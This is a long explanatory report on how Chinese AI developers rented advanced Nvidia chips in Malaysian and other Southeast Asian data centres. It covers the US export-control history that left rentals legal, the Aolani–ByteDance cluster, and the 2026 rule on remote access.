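# Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and the role of DayOne

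## What US law controlled, and who does what in a rented data centre

US export controls stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, which are used to train and run large AI models, without a US government licence. Until 19 November 2026, the controls did not stop those companies from renting the same chips in another country and using them over a network, and Chinese AI developers did so in Malaysia and its neighbours. Since then, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), has required suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS is the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls.

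### From chip maker to remote user

An offshore rental usually involves five companies. Nvidia designs the chips, and a server assembler, such as Dell or Supermicro, builds them into machines and ships these to the customer. Both firms know who is paying and where the machines are going, and they can refuse an order. They have little control after delivery. They can withhold repairs, software support and future shipments, but they do not normally see what the machines compute or for whom.

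The buyer is often a neocloud, a company that owns AI servers and rents out their computing power. It signs contracts with both the owner of the building and the customer, so it knows which company is paying for the computing and can cut that company off. It is less certain how much the neocloud knows about what the customer uses the computing for. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) notes that cloud providers can technically monitor their users' workloads but generally say that they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy.

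The data-centre building usually belongs to a landlord, or colocation operator, which rents out space, power and cooling for other companies' servers. Singapore-based DayOne is one such landlord. A landlord knows who its tenant is, meters the tenant's electricity and controls physical access, but it does not log in to the servers. If the tenant is a neocloud, the landlord may never deal with the neocloud's customers. It can still guess what kind of work the servers do from how much power they draw. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, counted about 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity under construction in Malaysia and argued that only AI could explain so much in one place.

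The Chinese customer uses the chips by remote access, which means using them over a network while they stay in a data centre in another country. It sends code and data to the servers from its own offices and retrieves the results, which for an AI developer may be a finished model. The customer knows exactly what the chips are doing but never owns or handles them.

In practice, these roles often overlap. One company may own both the building and the servers, as the largest American cloud firms often do. A Chinese company may also rent only the hall and install its own servers. Somebody then has to sell it the chips, and US law was much stricter on selling chips than on renting them out.

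### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods, software and technology need a licence to be exported from the United States, "reexported" from one foreign country to another, or transferred to a new user or use within a foreign country, which the rules call a "transfer (in-country)". Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the EAR still apply to them because the rules cover foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain US technology or software.

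BIS released its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. Sellers needed a licence to send the chips, or computers containing them, to China. BIS later wrote in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it wanted to keep foreign militaries and intelligence services from using advanced AI in planning, logistics, autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The licence requirement depended on where the chips were going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur could order them for delivery there.

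A year later BIS (2023) rewrote the controls, with effect from 17 November 2023. One change was to measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's operations per second in trillions multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Patel and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,831, compared with the new threshold of 4,800. A second measure, TPP divided by the area of the chip, covered smaller chips with high performance for their size.

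BIS also extended the licence requirement to cover three lists of countries of concern, with exceptions for some close partners. One of the three is Country Group D:5, the list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand stayed outside the requirement until BIS added them in November 2026.

In the third change, the most important for what follows, BIS extended the controls worldwide to any "entity headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country. Under this headquarters test, a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence just as its parent in Beijing does, however many holding companies lie between them. Patel and colleagues give the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would count as Chinese under a test of ultimate parentage because the Chinese group Geely owns most of it.

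Companies could apply for a licence to send the chips to China, but in 2023 BIS set a presumption of denial for those applications. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved some of the less powerful chips to case-by-case review.

### Why renting fell outside the controls

These rules did not cover a Chinese company that rented computing power instead of buying chips. The reason goes back to a letter that BIS sent on 13 January 2009, when cloud computing was new. Someone had asked whether a company is exporting anything when it lets customers run programs on its computers over the internet. BIS (2009) replied that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology.

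Two other answers in the letter later mattered for AI. BIS said that a provider "is not required to inquire about the nationality of the customer", and that it does not ordinarily become the exporter of data that a customer produces on the provider's machines and takes away. For a Chinese AI developer, that data may be a trained model.

The letter had limits. A provider still exports something if it sends the customer controlled software or non-public technical instructions. A US person also needs a licence for any service that they know will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the service will do so. BIS also tied its answers to the facts in the inquiry and warned that other facts "may result in different regulatory obligations". The inquirer had described a service typical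 of its time, in which customers drew on a shifting pool of machines and the provider could not see what they ran. A developer that reserves thousands of identical chips for months is a different sort of customer, but BIS's central reason, that nothing is shipped to the user, applies however many chips the customer uses.

In November 2014 BIS applied the same reasoning to online shops whose customers use software on the seller's server without downloading it. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found "no export of software". Lawyers often cite this letter as reaffirming the first, which it does, although it concerned software and not chip rental. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein concludes from the two letters that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centres from giving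 remote access to users in places where the chips themselves could not be sent without a licence.

A commenter on the October 2022 chip controls told BIS that Chinese users could send their work to computers in other countries, and asked the agency to clarify its intent in light of the 2009 letter. BIS answered in October 2023 that it was "also concerned" and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response", but it added no control on renting.

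The 2023 rule could be read as requiring a licence when a neocloud bought chips for a Chinese customer, but BIS's own conduct makes that reading hard to accept. The rule's headquarters test applies when a Chinese-headquartered company is a party to a transaction in the chips, and BIS's examples of a party include an "end-user". A Shanghai company that has thousands of chips to itself is their user in the everyday sense. But on the day it published the rule, BIS was still looking for a "regulatory response" to renting, which it would not have needed if the rule already covered it. The question is not quite settled. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), finds "contestable assertions" in the November 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier deployments. Tan, writing six months before that rule, called the rentals "perfectly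 legal", even in data centres inside the United States.

Tan adds that BIS could have restricted renting earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licences. One licence exception for computers already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines "either physically or computationally", though in 2009 BIS excused cloud providers that could not tell which machine a given user was on. But BIS could not have imposed licence conditions on a neocloud in Malaysia with no Chinese parent, because it needed no licence to buy the chips.

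### Renting, buying through a subsidiary, and diversion

Press reports and political speeches often conflate three things that US law treated very differently. The table shows the legal position of each between November 2023 and November 2026, using Malaysia as the example.

| | Who owns the chips | Where the chips are | US law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting | A neocloud with no Chinese parent | Malaysia | No licence needed, either to buy the chips or to rent them to a Chinese company |
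| Buying through a subsidiary | The Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Malaysia | Licence needed for the sale |
| Diversion | Anyone | Shipped on from Malaysia to China | Illegal without a licence |

The first two rows differ in who owns the chips, which can be established only from contracts and company records. The chips sit in the same kind of hall and do the same work, so a Chinese engineer using them might notice no difference. A neocloud that presents itself as Singaporean or Malaysian but has an ultimate parent in China belongs in the second row, whoever its customers are.

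Diversion, the movement of controlled chips to a place or user that the rules forbid, is in principle easier to detect, since an inspector can count the servers. It happened on some scale. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that traders had re-exported restricted Nvidia chips to China from countries outside the controls, and that clouds and marketplaces there were offering a meaningful number of H100s. That same month, BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. Neither finding is evidence against a neocloud that keeps its servers in place and rents them out. But a company that rents out servers can also divert chips, and a lawful rental business gives it a good reason to order chips in bulk.

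### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days the Biden administration tried to bring all of this under a single licensing scheme. BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any end user in any country, with exceptions. Patel and colleagues describe the result as three tiers of countries. The first tier contained the United States and 18 allies, the second contained most other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and the third contained Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

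The rule would have limited chip sales to second-tier countries, which had been unrestricted. A customer could still have bought up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, about 1,700 H100s, with only a notification to BIS. Larger orders would have counted against a national ceiling of about 50,000 H100s, or equivalent chips, from 2025 through 2027. A government could have doubled its ceiling by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

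Approved companies could exceed the limit. The big American cloud firms could expect approval, but could place no more than 7 per cent of their controlled computing power in any single second-tier country. A Malaysian company could apply for its own authorisation, which would allow it the equivalent of up to about 320,000 H100s by the end of the period if it met strict security standards and disclosed its customers.

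The ceiling was low compared with what developers were building in Malaysia. An H100 with its share of the server draws around 1.3 kilowatts, so 50,000 of them need about 65 megawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 3 gigawatts that Patel and colleagues had counted. For much of the remaining capacity, developers would have had to find approved tenants or do without advanced chips.

The rule contained no general ban on renting to Chinese companies, but it would have restricted the practice indirectly by limiting how many chips an unapproved neocloud could own. Patel and colleagues also expected that clouds would have to monitor their largest clusters to avoid training frontier models for Chinese customers. They thought smugglers could exploit the allowance for small orders by splitting their purchases among many buyers.

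None of the rule took effect in practice. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. A neocloud in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could therefore keep buying chips without a licence and renting them to Chinese customers. The rule remained in the regulations until BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. In drafting it, BIS had moved the headquarters test from one section of the EAR to another (Holland & Knight, 2026), so when the agency stopped enforcing the rule, some exporters asked whether the older test had lapsed too. Only in May 2026 did BIS issue guidance confirming that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence.

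## What Chinese companies rented in Malaysia and its neighbours, 2024 to early 2026

### Why Chinese demand went to Johor

Early coverage of Chinese technology companies in Malaysia focused more on buildings than chips. Azmi reported in *‘Non-aligned’ sanctuary Malaysia reels in Chinese data centres despite geopolitical risks* (2024) that cheap land, low building costs, tax breaks and nearness to Singapore were attracting the companies. Johor, the Malaysian state bordering Singapore, had plenty of open land, while space in Singapore was scarce and far more expensive. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend 1.5 billion ringgit ($317 million) on expanding its data centre in Malaysia. GDS, the Chinese company whose international arm became DayOne, had opened its first data centre in the region in Johor in August 2023.

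Some of this demand would probably have come without export controls. Doug Adams, chief executive of NTT Global Data Centers, told Asia Times in 2026 that most customers in the region would rather put their servers in and around Singapore than in Hong Kong. US security objections had also pushed companies to reroute undersea cables away from Hong Kong, some of them to Singapore. Fortune (2025), citing the advisory firm Baxtel, reported that Johor had more than 40 data centres in operation or under construction by April 2025, up from about a dozen in 2022. These figures don't show how many of the centres held advanced Nvidia chips or who was using them.

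### The hard-drive case

The earliest dated rental in the reporting on Malaysia began in July 2024 and became public almost a year later. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, described how a Chinese AI developer trained models on rented Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data centre. The report did not name the developer, the data centre or the chip model.

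In early March 2025, four of the developer's engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The developer had rented about 300 servers. Nvidia's standard AI server holds eight chips, so the engineers may have had about 2,400 chips.

They carried the data by hand because they thought it would be faster. Huang and Lin write that sending such volumes over the internet could take months. For 80 terabytes, that implies a connection of about 100 megabits a second, which would take roughly 74 days. A steady gigabit a second would take about a week. The hard drives were therefore a way round a slow or unreliable link, and a developer with a better one could have sent the data over the internet.

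Before flying the data out, the engineers spent more than eight weeks refining the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they expected major changes to be hard once the data had left China. They brought back several hundred gigabytes of results without any chips entering China. The results included the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output) and were about a hundredth of the size of the original data or less.

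In 2024 the developer's engineers had carried the drives in one piece of luggage, but in 2025 they split them between four suitcases to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs. The developer had first rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. In late 2024, as Nvidia and its vendors audited the users of their chips more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian entity instead, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

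The change of entity made no difference under US export rules, because renting needed no licence and the headquarters test covered purchases through either subsidiary. But Nvidia and its vendors could refuse to supply a data centre if they disliked its customers, and a local name on the contract made the customer harder to identify. Huang and Lin found the Malaysian company in a corporate registry document. They attribute their account of the preparations to unnamed people involved in them.

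The same report contains two other cases. Early in 2025 a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company, according to unnamed people familiar with the deal. The source for the second case is Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, who put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease out. The fund's manager signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Ooi said the fund had persuaded him to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

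Gary Wojtaszek, who sits on the boards of GDS and DayOne, told Asia Times that Chinese companies cannot import the chips, but "you can export your data to train your model" and then bring the model back. He has a business interest in the trade, but he has reason to know how it works. Citing industry experts, Asia Times also reports that Chinese firms either buy computing power in Southeast Asian data centres or install their own server cabinets there. If those cabinets held advanced Nvidia chips, the sale to the Chinese firm needed a US licence.

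### Malaysia's response

Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the Wall Street Journal on 18 June 2025, saying it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, according to an AFP report in Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry pointed out that Malaysian law did not class servers with Nvidia chips as controlled goods, and that data centres "are free to make their own commercial decisions". It also said that circumventing export controls was illegal, and offered to help other governments monitor trade in goods they controlled. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China required its companies to obey local law and opposed attempts to coerce other countries into restricting cooperation with it.

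In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring companies to get a permit to export US high-performance AI chips or ship them through the country. According to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, the purpose was to prevent the chips from being physically moved onward. In March the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of high-end Nvidia chips because it suspected that smugglers were moving them through Malaysia to China.

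The permit requirement does not apply to renting, because a rented chip stays in Malaysia. The engineers with the suitcases could have made the same trip in August 2025 without a permit, because they took home a trained model and left the chips behind. If anything, the requirement made renting more attractive by making it harder to divert chips.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

The first report to name large Chinese companies as training their main models this way came in November 2025. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint of a Financial Times story, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest large language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. Alibaba, which runs one of China's largest cloud businesses, makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance makes Doubao. Chinese demand had driven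 rapid growth in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, many of which had high-end Nvidia chips.

The claim about training rests on two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter. They said offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made specially for China. The story gives no number of chips and identifies no site. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper's questions, and Nvidia declined to comment.

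Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and operated, according to people familiar with the practice, so this would be renting rather than buying through a subsidiary. A data-centre operator in Singapore called it "all legally compliant". The Financial Times attributed the legality to the scrapping of the AI Diffusion Rule, although renting had been outside US controls long before that rule.

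Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of China, so a developer that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese client's own data has to do that work there. The companies were increasingly using Chinese-made chips for inference, which means running a model to answer users' requests. They also used Southeast Asian data centres to serve customers outside China, so they did not use all the chips they rented there for training.

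DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of the R1 model, was an exception. The Financial Times' sources said that it trained its models in China, on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the US bans. At about the same time, The Information reported that DeepSeek was using thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newest generation, which had come out of data centres in Southeast Asia (The Decoder repeats the report). Both accounts say that DeepSeek trained in China, but they disagree about where it got the chips. If The Information is right, the chips were diverted to China.

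### Aolani and ByteDance

The largest rental on record is between ByteDance and Aolani, a Singapore neocloud. It is also the only one for which reporters have identified the customer, the owner, the chip model and the number of chips. A group of investors that included the Singapore venture-capital firm K3 Ventures set up Aolani in late 2023, with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. From February 2025, Aolani leased servers with Nvidia H100 chips to ByteDance in Malaysia.

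In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported a far bigger plan, in which Aolani would install about 500 of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. Each rack holds 72 B200 chips, for a total of about 36,000. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion and come from Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia. The Journal relied on people familiar with the arrangements, company registry documents, and statements from Nvidia and Aolani. Other outlets repeated the story but added little independent evidence.

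ByteDance wanted the chips for AI research outside China and to meet demand from customers abroad, according to The Decoder. It could not have had them in China, because when the US relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026, it did not include Blackwell chips such as the B200. A B200 has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so ByteDance's cluster alone would have exceeded the ceiling of about 50,000 H100s that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule set for all of Malaysia.

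An Nvidia spokesperson defended the deal, saying that the export rules are designed to "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" and that Nvidia's compliance, finance and field teams clear every cloud partner before it receives any products. *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, the Tom's Hardware article that carried the statement, also reported that BIS was "on board" but quoted nobody from the agency. BIS may have had nothing to approve, because no licence is normally needed for Malaysia.

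Whether the plan counted as renting depended on who was buying the chips. Aolani said it complied with all export controls and that its customers neither owned the chips nor had any claim over them. But it also told the Journal that it was operating with about $100 million of hardware, and it was now proposing to buy about 25 times as much. Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was funding the expansion, although someone had reportedly made the first payments. Paying rent in advance would not by itself have made ByteDance the buyer, but the headquarters test might have applied if ByteDance was financing the purchase in return for a claim on the chips. Nobody has reported such a financing arrangement.

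Aolani appears to have carried out at least part of the plan. When the news broke, The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* reported what it would cost if "the plan goes through". By July 2026 Aolani was working with the software company Rafay Systems on one of the first deployments of a new Nvidia operating system on GB200 NVL72 racks, the type in the plan, according to Rafay's *Aolani and Rafay Collaborate* (2026). Neither company gave the number of racks.

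In September Aolani (2026) announced that it would install 22,000 Blackwell Ultras, a later model than the B200, in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to more than 48,000 chips. It therefore already had, or expected sooner, about 26,000. It could not have bought nearly that many for $100 million, so it must have obtained or ordered many more since March. But 26,000 is still well short of 36,000, and presumably includes the older H100s. Aolani did not mention ByteDance, but said that it would share revenue and receive credit support under its agreement with Nvidia, which suggests that Nvidia was now helping to finance its customer.

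Aolani had committed to about 80 megawatts of power in Malaysia in 2026 and signed letters of intent for another 500, to start in the second half of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). A GB200 NVL72 rack draws about 120 kilowatts, so 500 racks need around 60 megawatts before cooling. The 80 megawatts could therefore have powered most or all of the ByteDance cluster, although the commitment does not show that the racks arrived.

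Aolani was still getting business from ByteDance in November 2026. That month, lenders were reconsidering a $480 million loan to Aolani because of the new remote-access rule, according to *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Neither company has confirmed how many Blackwell chips ByteDance is using.

### How much computing power in all

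Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia. The available figures mostly measure buildings or money, and readers can easily mistake them for figures about Chinese use.

Data-centre capacity is the amount of power the buildings can supply. The property company Jones Lang LaSalle put it at nearly 2,000 megawatts across Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia in mid-2025, according to Huang and Lin. Fortune reported more than 1,500 megawatts in Johor alone in 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile because they would leave fewer than 500 megawatts for Singapore and the rest of the region covered. The Johor figure may include sites still under construction. Patel and colleagues' figure of 3 gigawatts for Malaysia covered only unfinished capacity. At Patel and colleagues' estimate of 1.3 kilowatts for each H100, 2,000 megawatts could run about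 1.5 million of the chips, but much of that capacity runs ordinary servers.

Investment totals are a less direct measure of chip use. Malaysia approved 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion) of data-centre investment between 2021 and mid-2026, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Approved projects may be years from opening, and the money also comes from many countries. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian firm, estimated that American cloud companies could move about 36 per cent of their overseas capacity back to the United States, and that this would affect about 10 per cent of Malaysia's pipeline. Together, these figures imply that American companies account for a little over a quarter of the pipeline, with the rest including demand from China and all other countries.

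Trade data are the best available clue to how many chips were installed. Huang and Lin found in Taiwanese figures that Malaysia imported $3.4 billion of AI chips and other processors from Taiwan in March and April 2025, more than in the whole of 2024. The category includes more than Nvidia's AI chips, and the figures do not show whether the chips stayed in Malaysia or who used them.

The two rentals with reported server counts total about 500 servers, or 4,000 chips at eight per server. That total excludes Aolani's H100s and whatever Blackwell chips it has installed for ByteDance. At other sites, the customer is known but the number of chips is not. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, a unit of the neocloud Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian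 group YTL. Faisal names two other landlords with sites in Malaysia: Bridge Data Centres, whose clients include ByteDance, and Digital Halo, whose clients include Alibaba.

Chinese companies almost certainly rented many more chips than these cases show, because those training leading models need many thousands each and have no reason to publicise where they rent them. But the reported cases account for only a small share of the region's capacity. The 4,000 chips would draw about 5 megawatts, or a quarter of one per cent of Jones Lang LaSalle's total. The full 36,000-chip cluster would take about 3 per cent.

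## How US rules on rented computing changed in 2026

### The May guidance on foreign subsidiaries

In May 2026 a dispute broke out in Washington over Chinese companies buying, rather than renting, advanced chips abroad. On 31 May BIS confirmed, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country.

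The doubt arose from the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into its worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, it did not say what would happen to the test. Hawkins reported in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Bloomberg) that some Trump officials and export-control practitioners concluded the test had lapsed. On their reading, a company could have legally shipped Nvidia's best chips to Alibaba in Singapore or Malaysia.

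An anonymous memo dated 29 May, "The floodgates have quietly opened", set out this reading and spread quickly through the government. BIS replied two days later that the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so its decision not to enforce the rule had never covered Chinese-headquartered buyers. A BIS official told Hawkins that anyone who had shipped to them without a licence had broken the law. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues instead that Commerce had "partially suspended controls" and left a loophole (FDD, 2026). The history of the test supports BIS, but a company that shipped chips during that year could reply that the agency had not told it that it needed a licence.

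Nobody knows how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. One chip-industry source told Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters that hundreds of thousands had been exported, but Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had happened. Some companies kept applying for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia, which suggests they thought the test still applied. Nvidia could not have used the gap, because BIS had imposed a separate licence requirement on it by letter. The firms that build its chips into servers might have, although Nvidia said its partners had always acted as though no gap existed. On 17 June BIS added, in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), that the guidance also covered products containing the chips.

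BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to go on using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice", and did not order anyone to switch chips off. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that BIS did not define the term, which could cover several kinds of data-centre company. The guidance changed nothing for a neocloud with no Chinese parent that rented chips to Chinese customers.

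### The review of offshore access

Renting came under scrutiny after July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that Moonshot "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. The GB300 is a Blackwell system. The two accusations are very different legally, because Moonshot's supplier would have needed a licence to sell it the servers, but Moonshot could rent GB300s in Thailand without one.

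A few days later BIS's enforcement arm began a review. In August The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, described two lists the reviewers were compiling. One named countries whose black markets moved restricted chips into China. The other named countries where Chinese companies used the chips remotely, although this was legal. A BIS spokesperson also confirmed an investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were accessing advanced US chips, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*.

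The Commerce Department had already shelved several draft rules, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. It was also unclear whether BIS, whose powers concern the movement of goods, could regulate cloud contracts.

### The arguments over restricting rental

The United States refuses to sell China some chips because of what they can compute, so supporters of a restriction see no sense in letting Chinese companies rent that computing power. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, said that adversaries must not "dodge our export controls by simply renting what they can't buy", according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). He and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, had just introduced the Cloud Security Act, a mild bill that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce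 Department.

According to Tan, they also argue that an army needs physical possession of chips for autonomous weapons, but that rented chips are good enough for training frontier models and analysing intelligence. They add that renting weakens Washington's bargaining position, since a Chinese developer with remote access to Blackwell chips has less need of the weaker ones that the United States is willing to license. Renting may also help Chinese developers take customers from the American companies that first paid to develop the technology.

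Opponents answer that the United States gains from the trade. Nvidia sells more chips, and it contends that foreign developers who work on American hardware become tied to that hardware. It said the controls had already "forfeited the world's second-largest commercial market to foreign competitors" and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". Chips in Malaysia, unlike those in Shenzhen, also stay within reach of US law. Washington can threaten to cut off access in a crisis, but Tan notes that it can carry out the threat only once, and doing so early might push Beijing to develop its own chips faster. US intelligence agencies can also legally collect information from American cloud providers about their foreign customers.

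The intelligence argument applies poorly to the rentals in Southeast Asia, because many involve neoclouds that are not American. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres outside the United States for this reason. The argument from dependence has a similar weakness, because Beijing was telling its technology companies to adopt Chinese chips while they still had access to American ones. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found no sign that selling Nvidia's H200 to China had slowed that effort.

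Some sceptics of cloud controls also doubt that any one customer rents enough computing to matter. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one. But the largest customers seek far more computing. Tan also reports that Tencent, the owner of WeChat, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, and ByteDance's plan with Aolani was more than twice as large.

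If compliance became too expensive, data centres might switch to Chinese chips, which would reduce Nvidia's sales without denying Chinese developers much computing power. Tan reports that China has very few AI chips to spare for export, so a restriction would be effective for now, but the shortage may not last.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over rented computing. The *Remote Access Security Act* adds "remote access" to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as a separate activity that BIS may control, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Tan describes the Act as redefining exports to include remote access. The text leaves that definition unchanged, but the effect is much the same.

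The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The bill itself bans nothing, so BIS would have to write rules, which could cover only Chinese customers or a wider group. BIS would have to keep one House and one Senate committee informed but would not need their approval.

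The bill would also cover data centres inside the United States. Selling chips to an American company for use in Virginia is not an export, so BIS has little power over what the company does with them, and a Chinese developer can rent them. Tan argues that Congress should deal with both kinds of rental together, because restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones.

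The House passed an earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill. That version went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August.

### The remote-access rule

The administration acted before the Senate. BIS filed its remote-access rule for public inspection on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect when it was published on 19 November. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November, which has caused some confusion about the date. The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Data centres that already supplied large amounts of computing power to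 Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence.

BIS said in the press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Stan also notes that Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule appeared, over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a neocloud that US officials suspect of diversion. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal. The scandal may explain the rule's timing, but officials had been drafting restrictions on offshore chips well before it.

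The rule controls the chips but not the rental service. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask. BIS also expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Indirect access also counts, so a neocloud cannot avoid the rule by renting to a reseller that it knows will serve a Chinese developer.

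The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If a neocloud in Johor buys 2,000 H100s for a Malaysian bank and a year later reassigns them to a Chinese developer, the new use counts as a transfer and the neocloud needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS has narrowed, but not overturned, its old position that computing services fall outside the EAR.

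BIS will consider these applications case by case. Its policy on purchases is stricter, since its January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) kept a presumption of denial for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. On paper, a Chinese company therefore has a better chance of a licensed rental than of a licensed purchase. The rule applies to exports and foreign transfers, so it does not stop Chinese companies from renting chips inside the United States.

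### How much computing power the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,831, so 758 of them fall just under the 12,000,000 threshold and 759 exceed it. That is about 95 servers of eight chips each, drawing roughly one megawatt. The threshold is low for a data centre, but high enough not to affect small customers.

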